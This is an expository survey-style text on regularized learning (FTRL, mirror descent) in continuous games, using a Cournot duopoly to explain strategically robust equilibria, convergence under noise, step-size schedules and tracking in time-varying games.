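Suppose both firms in the K = 3 duopoly are at capacity and use probes of size ρ = 0.1. A firm can't try producing 3.1, so it shifts its target inward to 2.9 and tosses a coin to decide between 3.0 and 2.8. To estimate its marginal profit, it multiplies its profit by 1/ρ = 10 if it produced 3.0, and by −10 if it produced 2.8. Its rival is doing the same, so the estimate is 180 or 186 in the first case and −173.6 or −179.2 in the second. The average is 3.3, close to the true marginal profit of 3, although each single estimate is far from it.

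In general, the average is off by an amount proportional to ρ, and the individual estimates are about 1/ρ in size. Smaller probes therefore reduce the bias but increase the noise.

### Strict equilibria in finite games

The theory of which equilibria attract learning players began with finite games, where a player has a score for every action. With the entropy penalty, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

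FTRL is popular partly because it has "no regret", meaning that over time players do about as well on average as they would have with the best fixed action. But this guarantee places few limits on how they actually play. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) adapts an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which two players beat every fixed action by at least 1/6 per round, yet use only actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

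Ritzberger and Weibull showed in 1995 where play settles under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of the entropy rule. A list of actions for each player is closed under better replies if, when everyone uses listed actions, switching to an unlisted one always lowers a player's payoff. Ritzberger and Weibull proved that a list attracts play from nearby if and only if it is closed in this sense. A list with one action per player is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. For a larger example, suppose both players in matching pennies also have a third action that always loses 2. Heads and tails never lose more than 1, so they form a closed list. Players who start close to it soon stop using the third action, although they may never settle on how often to play heads.

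*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that in finite games only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting under FTRL, whichever penalty players use. In these games, a player's own probabilities don't affect the payoff of each of their actions, so the rate at which a player's scores change doesn't depend on those scores. The flow of scores therefore preserves volume and can't shrink a region onto a mixed equilibrium. At a strict equilibrium the scores go to infinity, which is possible without any loss of volume. Continuous games don't have this obstacle. In the duopoly, a firm's marginal profit falls as its own output rises, and without noise even the interior equilibrium at K = 6 attracts play.

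Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) study noisy learning in discrete periods in *Survival of the strictest*. They call an equilibrium stochastically asymptotically stable if, for any probability below 1, players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it with at least that probability. In generic finite games, exactly the strict equilibria have this property. The result holds whether players see the payoff of every action or only of the one they chose. In the second case, players estimate the chosen action's payoff by dividing the payoff they received by the probability of choosing that action. They must also keep trying every action occasionally. In a typical schedule, the step size in round n shrinks like n^(−2/3) and the exploration rate like n^(−1/3).

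Their argument against mixed equilibria considers a player who mixes two actions. With some probability, the signals for the two actions differ by at least a fixed amount, which changes the gap between the actions' scores and so the player's probabilities. Play then leaves any neighbourhood of the equilibrium that is smaller than this change. This is a fairly weak kind of instability, because it rules out staying arbitrarily close to the equilibrium from the start but not returning later, when the steps are smaller.

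Boone and Mertikopoulos extended Ritzberger and Weibull's result on lists of actions to noisy learning in discrete time, and they allowed constant step sizes. They also note that every minimal closed list contains a connected set of equilibria that small payoff changes can't eliminate, which links learning to essential equilibria. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, found a gap in the convergence proof. The starting points from which it guarantees convergence don't include everything close to the list, unless the list is a single profile, so the gap doesn't affect the result for strict equilibria. The 2025 paper closes the gap for a continuous-time version of FTRL with noise.

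Cauvin and colleagues also show that stability depends on how noise enters. In their model, noise affects the payoffs that players add to their scores, and only strict equilibria are stable. In a model of imitation, where noise directly affects the growth of each action's share, every pure strategy profile is stable if there is enough noise, even those that are not equilibria.

In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study whether predicting the outcome of learning requires the sizes of the payoffs or only how players rank their options. The ranking is enough for lists of actions, since it determines whether a list is closed, but not for other sets of profiles. In one of their three-player games, no player would want to leave a certain set of profiles, but play that starts arbitrarily close to the set drifts away.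 They give a condition on the sizes of the payoffs that guarantees stability for any set.

### The theorem for continuous games

A finite game's strategically robust equilibria are its strict equilibria, and Lotidis and colleagues prove that the convergence result extends to strategically robust equilibria of continuous games. Let x* be such an equilibrium, and choose any δ > 0. If the players use FTRL with noisy gradients and a small enough constant step size, and start close enough to x*, then

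P(x_t converges to x*) ≥ 1 − δ.

The regularizer can be any strongly convex function, so every strategically robust equilibrium is dynamically robust. Mertikopoulos and Zhou had already proved a similar result for concave games, but with step sizes that shrink over time. The guarantee is only local because a game can have several such equilibria, and it is not certain because a run of bad signals at the start can push the players away from the equilibrium.

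The proof compares how fast the signals and the errors add up. At x* the gradient is inside the polar cone, so every feasible move lowers payoffs to first order. By continuity, the same is true near x*, at a rate of at least some c > 0 per unit of distance. Lotidis and colleagues choose finitely many directions z that together cover all the feasible ones, and follow the score in each:

⟨y_{t+1}, z⟩ = ⟨y_1, z⟩ + γ Σ⟨v(x_τ), z⟩ + γ Σ⟨U_τ, z⟩,

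where U_τ is the error in period τ and the sums run over the first t periods.

1. As long as play stays near x*, the sum of the true gradients contributes at most −cγt.
2. The errors average zero, so their sum grows only like γ√t. For a suitable exponent μ between 1/2 and 1, it stays below c(γt)^μ in every period at once, with a probability that approaches 1 as γ shrinks.
3. The quantity c + cγt is always greater than c(γt)^μ. If the players start with a lead of c in their scores, the errors can therefore never use it all up.
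4. With the lead intact, the mirror map keeps play near x*, which is what the first step assumed.
5. The score falls without limit in every direction z. Since the penalty is bounded on the action space, it can't make up for this, and x_t converges to x*.

With payoff-based feedback, the probes have to shrink. If the probe in period t has size t^(−p), the biases add up to about t^(1−p) and the errors to about t^(p+1/2). Both grow more slowly than t if p is between 0 and 1/2, which is the condition in the theorem. The players then converge with a constant step size even though their estimates become noisier.

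### The duopoly at capacity

Suppose K = 3 and demand is 8 or 18 with equal probability each period, instead of always 13. At capacity, each firm then observes a marginal profit of −2 or 8, so half the time it appears profitable to cut output.

With the Euclidean penalty and γ = 0.1, a firm's score falls by 0.2 in a bad period and rises by 0.8 in a good one. The firm cuts output only if its score drops below 3. Let q be the probability that the score ever falls 0.2 below its current level. Either this happens at once, or the score rises by 0.8 and then has to fall five times, so

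q = 1/2 + q⁵/2, which gives q ≈ 0.519.

If both firms start with a score of 4, they cut output only if the score falls by a net six steps of 0.2, which has probability q⁶, or about 2%. With a step size of 0.05, it must fall by a net eleven steps, which has probability 0.07%. A smaller step size therefore gives a smaller δ.

In this game, each firm's average marginal profit is at least 3 at every feasible profile, so its score rises by at least 0.3 per period on average. With probability 1, both firms eventually reach their capacity of 3 units and stay there, even if they start far from it.

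### Why memory matters

The Euclidean version of FTRL resembles projected gradient ascent, in which a player takes a step along the signal and then moves to the nearest feasible action:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + γ·v̂_t).

Here Π maps a point to the nearest feasible point. This update is a special case of mirror descent, which starts each period from the current action and does not retain how far past the boundary earlier signals would have moved it.

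Lotidis and colleagues illustrate the difference between projected gradient ascent and FTRL with a single player who receives u(x) = x on [0, 1], so x = 1 is strategically robust with a margin of 1. Suppose the signal is 1 plus an error of ±2 with equal probability, so it is 3 or −1. (They use errors of ±1, but the signal is then 0 or 2 and never points away from 1, so projected gradient ascent would stay there.) Under projected gradient ascent, a player at 1 moves to 1 − γ whenever the signal is −1, which continues to happen half the time. Under FTRL, the score rises by γ per period on average, and after a finite number of periods it never falls below 1 again.

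However, the projected player stays close to 1. In the long run, they are at 1 about 46% of the time and about 1.2γ away from it on average. They would also converge if the step size shrank at a suitable rate, whereas FTRL converges exactly even with a constant step size. With steep penalties, FTRL and mirror descent are the same procedure, because a player who never reaches the boundary can recover the score from the action.

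Memory can also delay adaptation to a lasting change. After 100 periods at capacity, a firm with the Euclidean penalty and γ = 0.1 has a score of about 33. If average demand then drops permanently to 9, its marginal profit at capacity is −1 and the equilibrium output is 2.67. The score falls by 0.1 per period, so the firm keeps producing 3 units for about 300 periods. A firm using projected gradient ascent would start cutting output immediately.

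Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, show that such delays can last forever even if the payoff function never changes. They construct an infinitely differentiable objective on a compact convex set for which noiseless continuous-time FTRL with the Euclidean penalty never approaches a point that satisfies the first-order condition. Two coordinates follow a wave that slows over time. Along the wave, the gradients in the other coordinates alternate between negative and positive, and the player could always gain by raising one of these coordinates. But the sum of past gradients in each of them remains negative, so FTRL keeps them all at zero. The objective rises throughout. Projected gradient flow, which responds to the current gradient, does approach the first-order condition.

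Such behaviour requires an unusual objective. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the same rule converges to a point satisfying the first-order condition if the objective is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point) and the action set is a polytope. These conditions hold in all finite potential games. Their counterexample is consistent with the theorem of Lotidis and colleagues, which concerns players who start near a strategically robust equilibrium.

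If FTRL without noise converges, the limit satisfies the first-order condition. In concave games this makes it an equilibrium, as Lotidis and colleagues state, but in other games it may not be one. For example, a player with payoff x² on [−1, 1] who starts at 0 never moves, even though 0 minimizes the payoff.

### How fast the players converge

The penalty doesn't affect whether players converge to a strategically robust equilibrium, but it does determine how fast. Lotidis and colleagues derive the rate for action sets of the form {x : Ax = b, x ≥ 0} and penalties that add up a function θ of each coordinate. The distance to equilibrium after t periods is then

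(θ′)⁻¹(−Θ(t)),

where Θ(t) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to t. If θ′ never gets as low as −Θ(t), the distance is zero.

A firm's output fits this form if we add its unused capacity s as a second coordinate, so that x + s = 3. The output that FTRL chooses satisfies θ′(x) − θ′(s) = y. When the score y is large, x is close to 3, so θ′(s) is approximately θ′(3) − y. Solving for s gives the approximate unused capacity under each penalty.

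- **Euclidean**, θ(z) = z²/2. The slope θ′(z) = z can't be negative, so unused capacity is exactly zero once the score is large enough.
- **Entropy**, θ(z) = z log z. The slope is 1 + log z, so unused capacity is about 3e^(−y).
- **Square root**, θ(z) = −2√z. The slope is −1/√z, so unused capacity is about 1/(y + 0.58)².

The score grows in proportion to time, so the firm reaches capacity in finite time with the Euclidean penalty. Its unused capacity shrinks exponentially with the entropy penalty and as t^(−2) with the square-root penalty. If both firms start at 1.5 units with γ = 0.1 and no noise, their unused capacity is as follows.

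| Penalty | After 10 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 (since period 3) | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.04 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Square root | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Noise changes the constants but not the form of these rates, because it adds up more slowly than the signals. The rates are also the same with payoff-based feedback. Boone and Mertikopoulos found the same three rates in finite games, with the sum of the step sizes so far in place of t. Shrinking the steps therefore slows convergence. With a constant γ of 0.1, the score of a firm at capacity rises by 30 in 100 periods. If the step size in period t is 0.1/t, it rises by only 1.6.

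The margin also affects the speed of learning. With K = 3.9, the marginal profit at capacity is 0.3 instead of 3, so the scores of firms at capacity grow a tenth as fast. The growth rate falls to zero as K approaches 4, which leaves open what learning does at a corner where the margin is zero.

### A corner with no margin

Lotidis and colleagues examine this question with a single player who chooses x from [0, 1] and receives

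u(x) = −(3/4)x^(4/3).

The best choice is 0. The marginal payoff, −x^(1/3), is zero there, so the equilibrium isn't strategically robust. Still, raising the marginal payoff by ε everywhere moves the best choice only to ε³, which is 0.001 for ε = 0.1.

The player receives the marginal payoff plus a standard normal error and uses a step size below 1. Lotidis and colleagues prove that, from every starting point, the player's action converges to 0 with probability zero under the penalty x log x and with probability one under the penalty −2√x.

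To see why, let z = −y, so that x converges to 0 exactly when z goes to infinity. In each period,

z_{t+1} = z_t + γ·x_t^(1/3) − γU_t.

This is a random walk with an upward drift that weakens as x approaches 0. With the penalty x log x, the action is x = e^(−z−1) and the drift is γ·e^(−(z+1)/3). With the penalty −2√x, the action is x = 1/z² and the drift is γ·z^(−2/3).

John Lamperti's 1960 criterion determines which of these pulls is strong enough. Suppose a random walk on the positive numbers has errors with variance σ² and an average upward pull of f(z) at height z. If f(z) is at most σ²/(2z) for all large z, the walk keeps returning to low levels. If f(z) is at least θσ²/(2z) for some θ > 1 and all large z, it escapes to infinity. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/z because the errors take roughly z²/σ² periods to bring the walk down from height z. A pull of f adds f·z²/σ² in that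 time, which offsets a fall of z only if f is at least of order σ²/z.

In the example, σ = γ, so the threshold is γ²/(2z). The exponential pull eventually drops below this threshold, and z keeps returning to low levels, whereas a pull of γ·z^(−2/3) stays above it, so z escapes.

With x log x, x_t has probability zero of converging to 0, but in the long run it is still close to 0 most of the time. The score behaves like a random walk with a floor, which spends a shrinking share of its time near the floor, so the probability that x_t exceeds any fixed positive level tends to zero. However, x_t continues to make rare excursions away from 0. These matter little to a player who only needs to be close to the best choice most of the time, but they matter if even one large deviation would be harmful.

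Marginal profits are also zero at capacity in the K = 4 duopoly. If each firm has s units of unused capacity, their marginal profits are 3s. With the square-root penalty, s is about 1/y² at a high score y, so the pull toward capacity is proportional to 1/y². That is below Lamperti's threshold, and the firms don't converge to (4, 4). The pull is even weaker with the entropy penalty, and with the Euclidean penalty it is zero once the score exceeds 4.

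This is why the example uses an unusual exponent. If the payoff were −x²/2, the marginal payoff would be −x and the square-root penalty would fail too. The penalty succeeds in the example only because x^(1/3) is much larger than x when x is small.

### Is strategic robustness necessary?

Lotidis and colleagues conclude from the example that strategic robustness is "essentially necessary" for robust convergence. The example proves only that the convergence theorem would be false if it covered all corner equilibria, because this one attracts players with one regularizer and not with another. Neither the example nor any theorem of theirs shows that every equilibrium that isn't strategically robust fails under some regularizer.

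Results on strict equilibria settle this question for finite games. When every action set is an interval, a short argument with the Euclidean penalty settles it for corners. Suppose a corner equilibrium isn't strategically robust, every player's signals contain errors that are independent across periods, and play converges to this corner. Then some player i has a marginal payoff of zero at the corner.

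If play converges to the corner, any player with a nonzero marginal payoff there reaches their end of the interval and stays, as the firms do when K = 3. Player i, and anyone else with a marginal payoff of zero, can't stay just short of their end, because the errors would keep moving them a fixed distance away. So from some period on, everyone is exactly at the corner. Player i's signals then average zero, and their score is a random walk without drift. Such a walk eventually falls below any level, including the one needed to keep player i at the corner, so play can't have converged.

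Equilibria in which some player is strictly inside their interval fail for the simpler reason that every error moves that player. For action sets of other shapes, such as a disc or a general polytope, neither this argument nor the x^(4/3) example rules out an equilibrium that attracts learning players under every regularizer without being strategically robust.

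## Learning near an interior equilibrium under noise

With K = 3, a firm's score can rise far above the level at which it produces at capacity, so bad readings can lower the score without changing its output. An interior equilibrium has no such surplus. With K = 6 and the Euclidean penalty, a firm produces exactly 4 units only when its score is exactly 4, and every new reading changes the score.

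### Why play never settles

Lotidis and colleagues prove that FTRL with a constant step size converges to an interior equilibrium with probability zero, whatever the regularizer and the starting point. They assume that the errors are independent draws from one distribution, with mean zero and nonzero variance in every direction.

If play converged to an interior equilibrium x*, the scores would have to converge too, apart from changes that affect nobody's action, such as adding the same amount to all of a player's scores in a finite game. So the change in the scores each period, γ(v(x_t) + U_t), would have to shrink to zero. The true gradient v(x_t) does shrink to zero, because it is zero at x*, but the errors U_t don't, because independent draws exceed some fixed size infinitely often.

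The theorem requires errors in only one relevant direction. If the 13 in the demand function becomes 12 or 14 each day, both firms get the same error, which is enough to keep them from settling.

The argument assumes almost nothing about the game. It applies to the duopoly, where marginal profits push the firms back toward (4, 4), but also to matching pennies, where payoffs do not push players toward the equilibrium, and to equilibria that players move away from even without noise. Lotidis and colleagues prove only that play does not settle at an interior equilibrium, although they say that it "diverges". Their theorem does not determine how far play strays, which varies a great deal between games.

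### How far the firms stray

Let e_t be the difference between the firms' outputs and (4, 4). As long as both outputs are strictly between 0 and 6, the Euclidean penalty gives

e_{t+1} = e_t − γAe_t + γU_t,

where A is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If both firms produce too much by the same amount, each one's marginal profit falls by 3 times that amount. If one produces too much and the other too little by the same amount, the correction is only 1 times the error. These are the two eigendirections of A, with λ = 3 and λ = 1.

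In each direction, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γλ per period and then receives a new shock with variance γ²σ². The variance s stops changing when

s = (1 − γλ)²s + γ²σ², which gives s = γσ²/(λ(2 − γλ)).

With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is about 0.053 for λ = 1 and 0.020 for λ = 3. The root-mean-square distance from (4, 4), which I will call the spread, is therefore about 0.27, and each firm's output has a standard deviation of 0.19. The capacity limit is more than ten standard deviations away, so it makes no practical difference. Average profit per firm is 15.98 instead of 16.

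If the only noise is that demand is either 12 or 14, it doesn't affect the difference between the firms' outputs. If both firms start at 4, each firm's error shrinks to 0.7 of its size every period and then moves up or down by 0.1. The error therefore never exceeds 1/3, and both firms always produce between 3.67 and 4.33.

A smaller step reduces the spread but slows the correction of large errors. For σ = 1:

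| Step size γ | Spread around (4, 4) | Periods to halve a gap between the firms' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 693 |

Steps above 2/3 are too large because, even without noise, the firms overcorrect an error in total output and end up with a larger error in the opposite direction.

The regularizer changes the variances but not the pattern. With the entropy penalty, a firm producing 4 of a possible 6 units raises its output by 4/3 units for each unit increase in its score. Near equilibrium, this is the same as the Euclidean rule with a step one third larger, and the two variances become about 0.071 and 0.028.

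### Which games keep play close

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, a companion to the paper on robust equilibria, ask how often noisy FTRL visits each part of the action space. In strongly monotone games, play stays mostly near the equilibrium. At distance r, the payoff gradient pulls play inward at a rate of at least αr² times the step size, while the shocks push it outward by an amount proportional to the step size squared. The two balance at a squared distance proportional to γ. The paper's bound on this distance is

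r_σ² = γ(σ² + β²)/(αk),

where σ² now bounds the total variance of the errors, k measures how strongly convex the regularizer is, and β is a constant that depends on the payoffs.

For any r > r_σ, the average time until play first comes within r of the equilibrium is finite, and at most proportional to 1/(γ(r² − r_σ²)). If the equilibrium is interior, play also has a unique long-run distribution, whatever the starting point. If the ball of radius r around the equilibrium fits inside the action space, play spends at most a fraction r_σ²/r² of its time in the long run more than r away from the equilibrium. These bounds are loose, and the exact calculation for the duopoly gives a much smaller spread.

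Play also returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, but this rarely matters. If the errors are normal, two firms that start at (1, 1) will eventually both produce about 1 unit again. With γ = 0.1, however, that outcome is about 30 standard deviations from the mean.

The opposite case is a *null-monotone* game, where the monotonicity inequality always holds with equality, so the gradients never pull two profiles together. In the paper's example, player 1 receives −x_1x_2 and player 2 receives x_1x_2, and both can choose any real number. If they follow their gradients continuously and without noise, they circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance. With noise of variance σ² per unit of time for each player, their average squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time. The average time until they get closer to the equilibrium than they started is infinite,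 and play has no long-run distribution. If each player instead receives minus half the square of their own action, plus a term that depends only on the other player's action, the average squared distance converges to σ².

In discrete time, Lotidis and colleagues prove that the average distance from equilibrium in null-monotone games also grows without limit, under a condition on the regularizer that fits unbounded action sets. With the Euclidean regularizer, the distance grows even without noise. Each step in the example is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium, so it multiplies the squared distance by 1 + γ², an increase of 1% per period for γ = 0.1.

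Bounded action sets stop the drift at the edge. In the paper's simulations of a bilinear game on a square, noisy players with the entropy penalty spent most of their time near the extremes. For finite games, Cauvin and colleagues show that their continuous-time version of noisy FTRL can converge only to pure equilibria.

Many monotone games are neither strongly monotone nor null-monotone. Lotidis and colleagues expect play to wander in the directions without a pull and to stay close in the others, but they leave the proof to future work. Strong monotonicity isn't always necessary for play to stay close. Suppose a single player has payoff −x⁴/4, so the pull of −x³ almost vanishes near the best choice. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the spread is about 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the payoff −x²/2. Halving the spread requires a step about 16 times smaller for the flatter payoff, compared with 4 times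 smaller for −x²/2.

### Steps that shrink

The impossibility result depends on each shock having the same weight as the last. Mertikopoulos and Zhou let the step size γ_n shrink with the number of periods n, subject to two conditions:

Σγ_n = ∞ and Σγ_n² < ∞.

The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that players can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, which keeps the total variance of the shocks finite. Steps of n^(−β) satisfy both conditions if β is more than 1/2 and at most 1. With such steps, players in a strictly monotone game converge to its unique equilibrium with probability 1 from any starting point. This requires that the errors in the observed gradients average zero and have bounded variance, that the gradients not change too abruptly, and that the regularizer meet a technical condition, which the Euclidean and entropy penalties satisfy. Bravo and colleagues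 extended the result to players who observe only their own payoffs.

The proof follows an energy function that, for the Euclidean penalty at an interior equilibrium, is half the squared distance to it. In each period, the energy changes by at most the sum of

- a pull of γ_n⟨v(x_n), x_n − x*⟩, which is negative away from equilibrium,
- a noise term proportional to γ_n, which averages zero, and
- a term proportional to γ_n², which adds up to a finite amount.

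With a constant step size, the last term never vanishes, and it balances the pull toward the equilibrium at a positive distance from it. With a shrinking step size, the pull eventually exceeds the last term at every positive distance, and play follows the noise-free, continuous-time version of the process more and more closely.

If the errors have finite moments of every order, as normal errors do, any β above 0 and up to 1 works.

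The drawback is slower convergence. Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that with suitable steps the quantity ⟨v(x), x* − x⟩, which is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere, falls like 1/√n when averaged over the first n periods. Halving this average therefore takes four times as many periods. The duopoly shows how much the choice of step schedule matters. Suppose the firms start with outputs of 5 and 3, and σ = 1.

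| Step size in period n | Typical distance from (4, 4) after 10,000 periods |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1/n^0.6 | 0.05 |
| 1/n | 0.01 |
| 0.1/n | 0.53 |

All three shrinking schedules guarantee convergence, but 0.1/n is worse than not shrinking the step. After 10,000 periods, it has closed only 63% of the gap between the firms, which a constant step of 0.1 does in about ten periods. The schedule 1/n works well because the weaker of the two corrections happens to be λ = 1. If marginal profits responded a tenth as strongly to output, 1/n would close the gap as slowly as 0.1/n does here. So firms that don't know how strong this response is can't tell in advance whether 1/n will work well.

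Shrinking steps also slow learning at corners, where noise isn't a lasting problem. So constant steps suit the K = 3 duopoly and shrinking steps the K = 6 one, but firms that are still learning may not know which market they are in. This is one reason to care about constant steps. Lotidis and colleagues add that practitioners prefer them because they are easier to tune and reach the neighbourhood of a solution faster.

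### Variational stability

Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove their convergence theorem for a wider class than monotone games. They call a profile x* variationally stable if

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for all x near x*, with equality only at x*.

The first-order condition for an equilibrium has v(x*) in place of v(x). The new condition uses the gradient at the players' current profile x and requires it to point at least partly toward x*. If the inequality holds for every feasible x, x* is globally stable. The name alludes to evolutionary stability, which has the same form when a large population plays a finite game.

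The equilibrium x* of a strictly monotone game is globally stable, since monotonicity gives ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0. But an equilibrium can be globally stable even if the game isn't monotone. If a single player chooses x from [−3, 3] and receives −log(1 + x²), the marginal payoff always points toward 0 but weakens once |x| exceeds 1, which violates monotonicity. Still, x = 0 is globally stable, so the player converges to it with probability 1.

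A strategically robust equilibrium is also variationally stable, because the gradients near it point toward it. The duopoly's equilibrium is therefore variationally stable for K = 3, K = 4 and K = 6, and with shrinking steps the firms reach it in all three cases. For equilibria that are only locally stable, Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove convergence with probability as close to 1 as desired if players start nearby and the steps are small enough.

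Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the payoff gradient at an interior equilibrium x*. If (J + Jᵀ)/2 is negative definite, x* is stable. In the duopoly, this matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so the equilibrium is stable.

Adaptive learning rules can work under a weaker condition. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) drops the requirement that equality hold only at equilibrium, which admits zero-sum games such as the bilinear example. It proves that each player's total regret stays below a constant if all players use one of its algorithms. The stricter kind of condition is still used for harder problems. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) assumes it to prove that players in a class of stochastic games reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Without such structure, computing an equilibrium of these games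 is PPAD-hard.

### Avoided equilibria and false limits

Outside these classes, noise may not be the main problem. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that players who each follow their own gradient can fail to reach some equilibria and can reach points that are not equilibria.

Suppose Betty chooses u_1 and Sue chooses u_2, both in [−1, 1], with costs u_1²/2 − 1.1u_1u_2 for Betty and u_2²/2 − u_1u_2 for Sue. If either plays 0, the other's best reply is 0, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. But if both play 0.1, Betty would rather play 0.11, Sue then matches her, and they keep moving away from 0. They end up at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they start. If 1.1 is replaced by 0.9, they return to (0, 0).

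With 1.1, the origin is a strict saddle, a point that attracts play along some directions and repels it along others. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough, the starting points from which noiseless gradient play converges to a strict saddle have measure zero. In this example they form a single line. If the noise has a component in every direction and the steps satisfy the two summability conditions, play converges to a strict saddle with probability zero, so shrinking the steps doesn't make play converge to these equilibria.

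Avoiding unstable equilibria can help both players. Suppose both have the same cost, x_1²/2 − 2x_1x_2 + x_2²/2. At (0, 0), neither player can lower this cost by deviating alone, but at (1, 1) it is −1 instead of 0. Gradient play moves away from the origin toward lower costs.

Avoiding strict saddles is less welcome when the saddle is the equilibrium that players are looking for. Mazumdar and colleagues tested how often this happens in linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark in which two players steer a shared system and each has a quadratic cost. For each setting of the cost parameters, they drew 1,000 random systems, computed a global equilibrium of each game, and checked whether it was a strict saddle. In the worst settings, it was a strict saddle in about a quarter of the games.

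Gradient play can also settle where there is no equilibrium. Suppose player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes

f = 3x_1²/2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2²/2.

If player 1 stays at 0, then 0 is player 2's worst possible response, and player 2 gains by moving in either direction. So (0, 0) is not even a local equilibrium, yet play converges to it from every starting point. When player 2 moves to x_2, player 1 moves toward −2x_2/3. Player 2's marginal payoff there is −x_2/3, so player 2 moves back toward 0. An observer who saw the players come to rest at (0, 0) would probably take it for an equilibrium.

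The answers depend on the class of game. The table leaves out degenerate equilibria, such as that of the bilinear game.

| | Does every local equilibrium attract gradient play? | Is every attracting point a local equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone | yes | yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | yes | no |
| Potential | no | yes |
| General | no | no |

Gradient play need not converge to a point. Mazumdar and colleagues note that in a two-player game it can follow the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle. In a three-player game it can follow the Lorenz system, which is chaotic.

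Every variationally stable point is a local equilibrium, so variational stability rules out limits that aren't equilibria. It is stricter than being an equilibrium that attracts gradient play, although Mazumdar and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Suppose the players' costs are x_1²/2 + 4x_1x_2 and x_2²/2. Under gradient play, x_2 goes to 0 regardless of x_1, and x_1 then does too, so the origin attracts play from every starting point. But the origin isn't variationally stable, because play that starts at (1, −1) at first moves further away from it.

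### Is "not dynamically robust" a fair verdict?

With constant steps and persistent noise, learning doesn't converge to any interior equilibrium, as Lotidis and colleagues' theorem defines convergence. But this result is too coarse to judge whether an equilibrium predicts what learning players do, because it groups together three very different cases. In the K = 6 duopoly, the firms stay within a few tenths of a unit of equilibrium and lose about 0.1% of their profit. In the bilinear game, players drift away and don't come back on average. In Betty and Sue's game with a coefficient of 1.1, they leave the equilibrium even without noise.

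A small change in K can also reverse the long-run prediction while barely affecting behaviour for many periods. With K = 3.999, the duopoly's equilibrium is a strategically robust corner, so the firms eventually settle at it. With K = 4.001, the equilibrium is interior and they never settle. But the marginal profit at the corner is 0.003, so with σ = 1 its accumulated effect takes about 110,000 periods to match that of the noise. Until then, the firms behave much the same in both cases.

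A fairer test of an interior equilibrium is whether learning stays near it, within a distance that players can make arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps. Staying near an equilibrium is to convergence roughly what an essential equilibrium is to a strategically robust one. Interior equilibria of strongly monotone games pass this test, and the other two examples fail it. Exact convergence is still worth asking for when even a rare, small deviation would be harmful, but it requires either a corner equilibrium with a positive margin or a shrinking step.

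## Following the equilibrium of a game that keeps changing

In a fixed game, shrinking steps let the duopoly's firms settle at (4, 4) despite noisy readings. If demand keeps changing, small steps make the firms respond too slowly to follow the equilibrium. Duvocelle and colleagues work out when learning players can follow it.

### A new game every round

In their model, the players face a different stage game in each round t, with payoffs u_{i,t} and payoff gradient v_t. The players and their action sets stay the same, and a player who sits out a round is treated as having zero payoff and no effect on the others. Every stage game is concave, and its gradients are bounded and don't change too abruptly between nearby action profiles. The sequence of games is otherwise arbitrary, so it can be random or depend on what the players did earlier.

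The players know none of this. A commuter who picks a route each morning doesn't know how many others will pick it, or how the roads will change next week. After each round, a player gets either a noisy reading of their own marginal payoff or, in the harder version, only the payoff they received.

Players learn by mirror descent, with step size γ_t in round t. Its Euclidean version is projected gradient ascent, which adapts to a change sooner than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) because it doesn't keep a running total of past gradient feedback.

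### Regret and tracking error

A player's static regret compares what they earned with what the best single action would have earned against the others' actual choices X_{−i,t}:

Reg_i(T) = max over x_i of Σ_t [u_{i,t}(x_i; X_{−i,t}) − u_{i,t}(X_t)].

Dynamic regret lets the comparison action change every round:

DynReg_i(T) = Σ_t [max over x_i of u_{i,t}(x_i; X_{−i,t}) − u_{i,t}(X_t)].

A player has "no regret" of either kind if the total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average per round goes to zero.

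The tracking error is the average squared distance between the players' actions and the equilibrium x*_t of the current stage game:

(1/T) Σ_t ‖X_t − x*_t‖².

(Duvocelle and colleagues use the name for the sum, before dividing by T.) An average over all rounds can hide players' recent failure to follow the equilibrium. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, therefore give recent rounds more weight.

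Suppose demand in the K = 6 duopoly alternates between 11 and 15, and both firms always produce 4 units. No other fixed output would have earned either firm more, so their static regret is zero. But a firm's best reply to its rival's 4 units is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high, so each firm's dynamic regret grows by 1 per round. The equilibrium output is 3.33 in one round and 4.67 in the next, so each firm's output is always 0.67 away from equilibrium.

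Players with low static regret can thus be away from equilibrium in every round. Low static regret guarantees little even in a fixed game, where the earlier example showed that players can beat every fixed action while using only bad ones.

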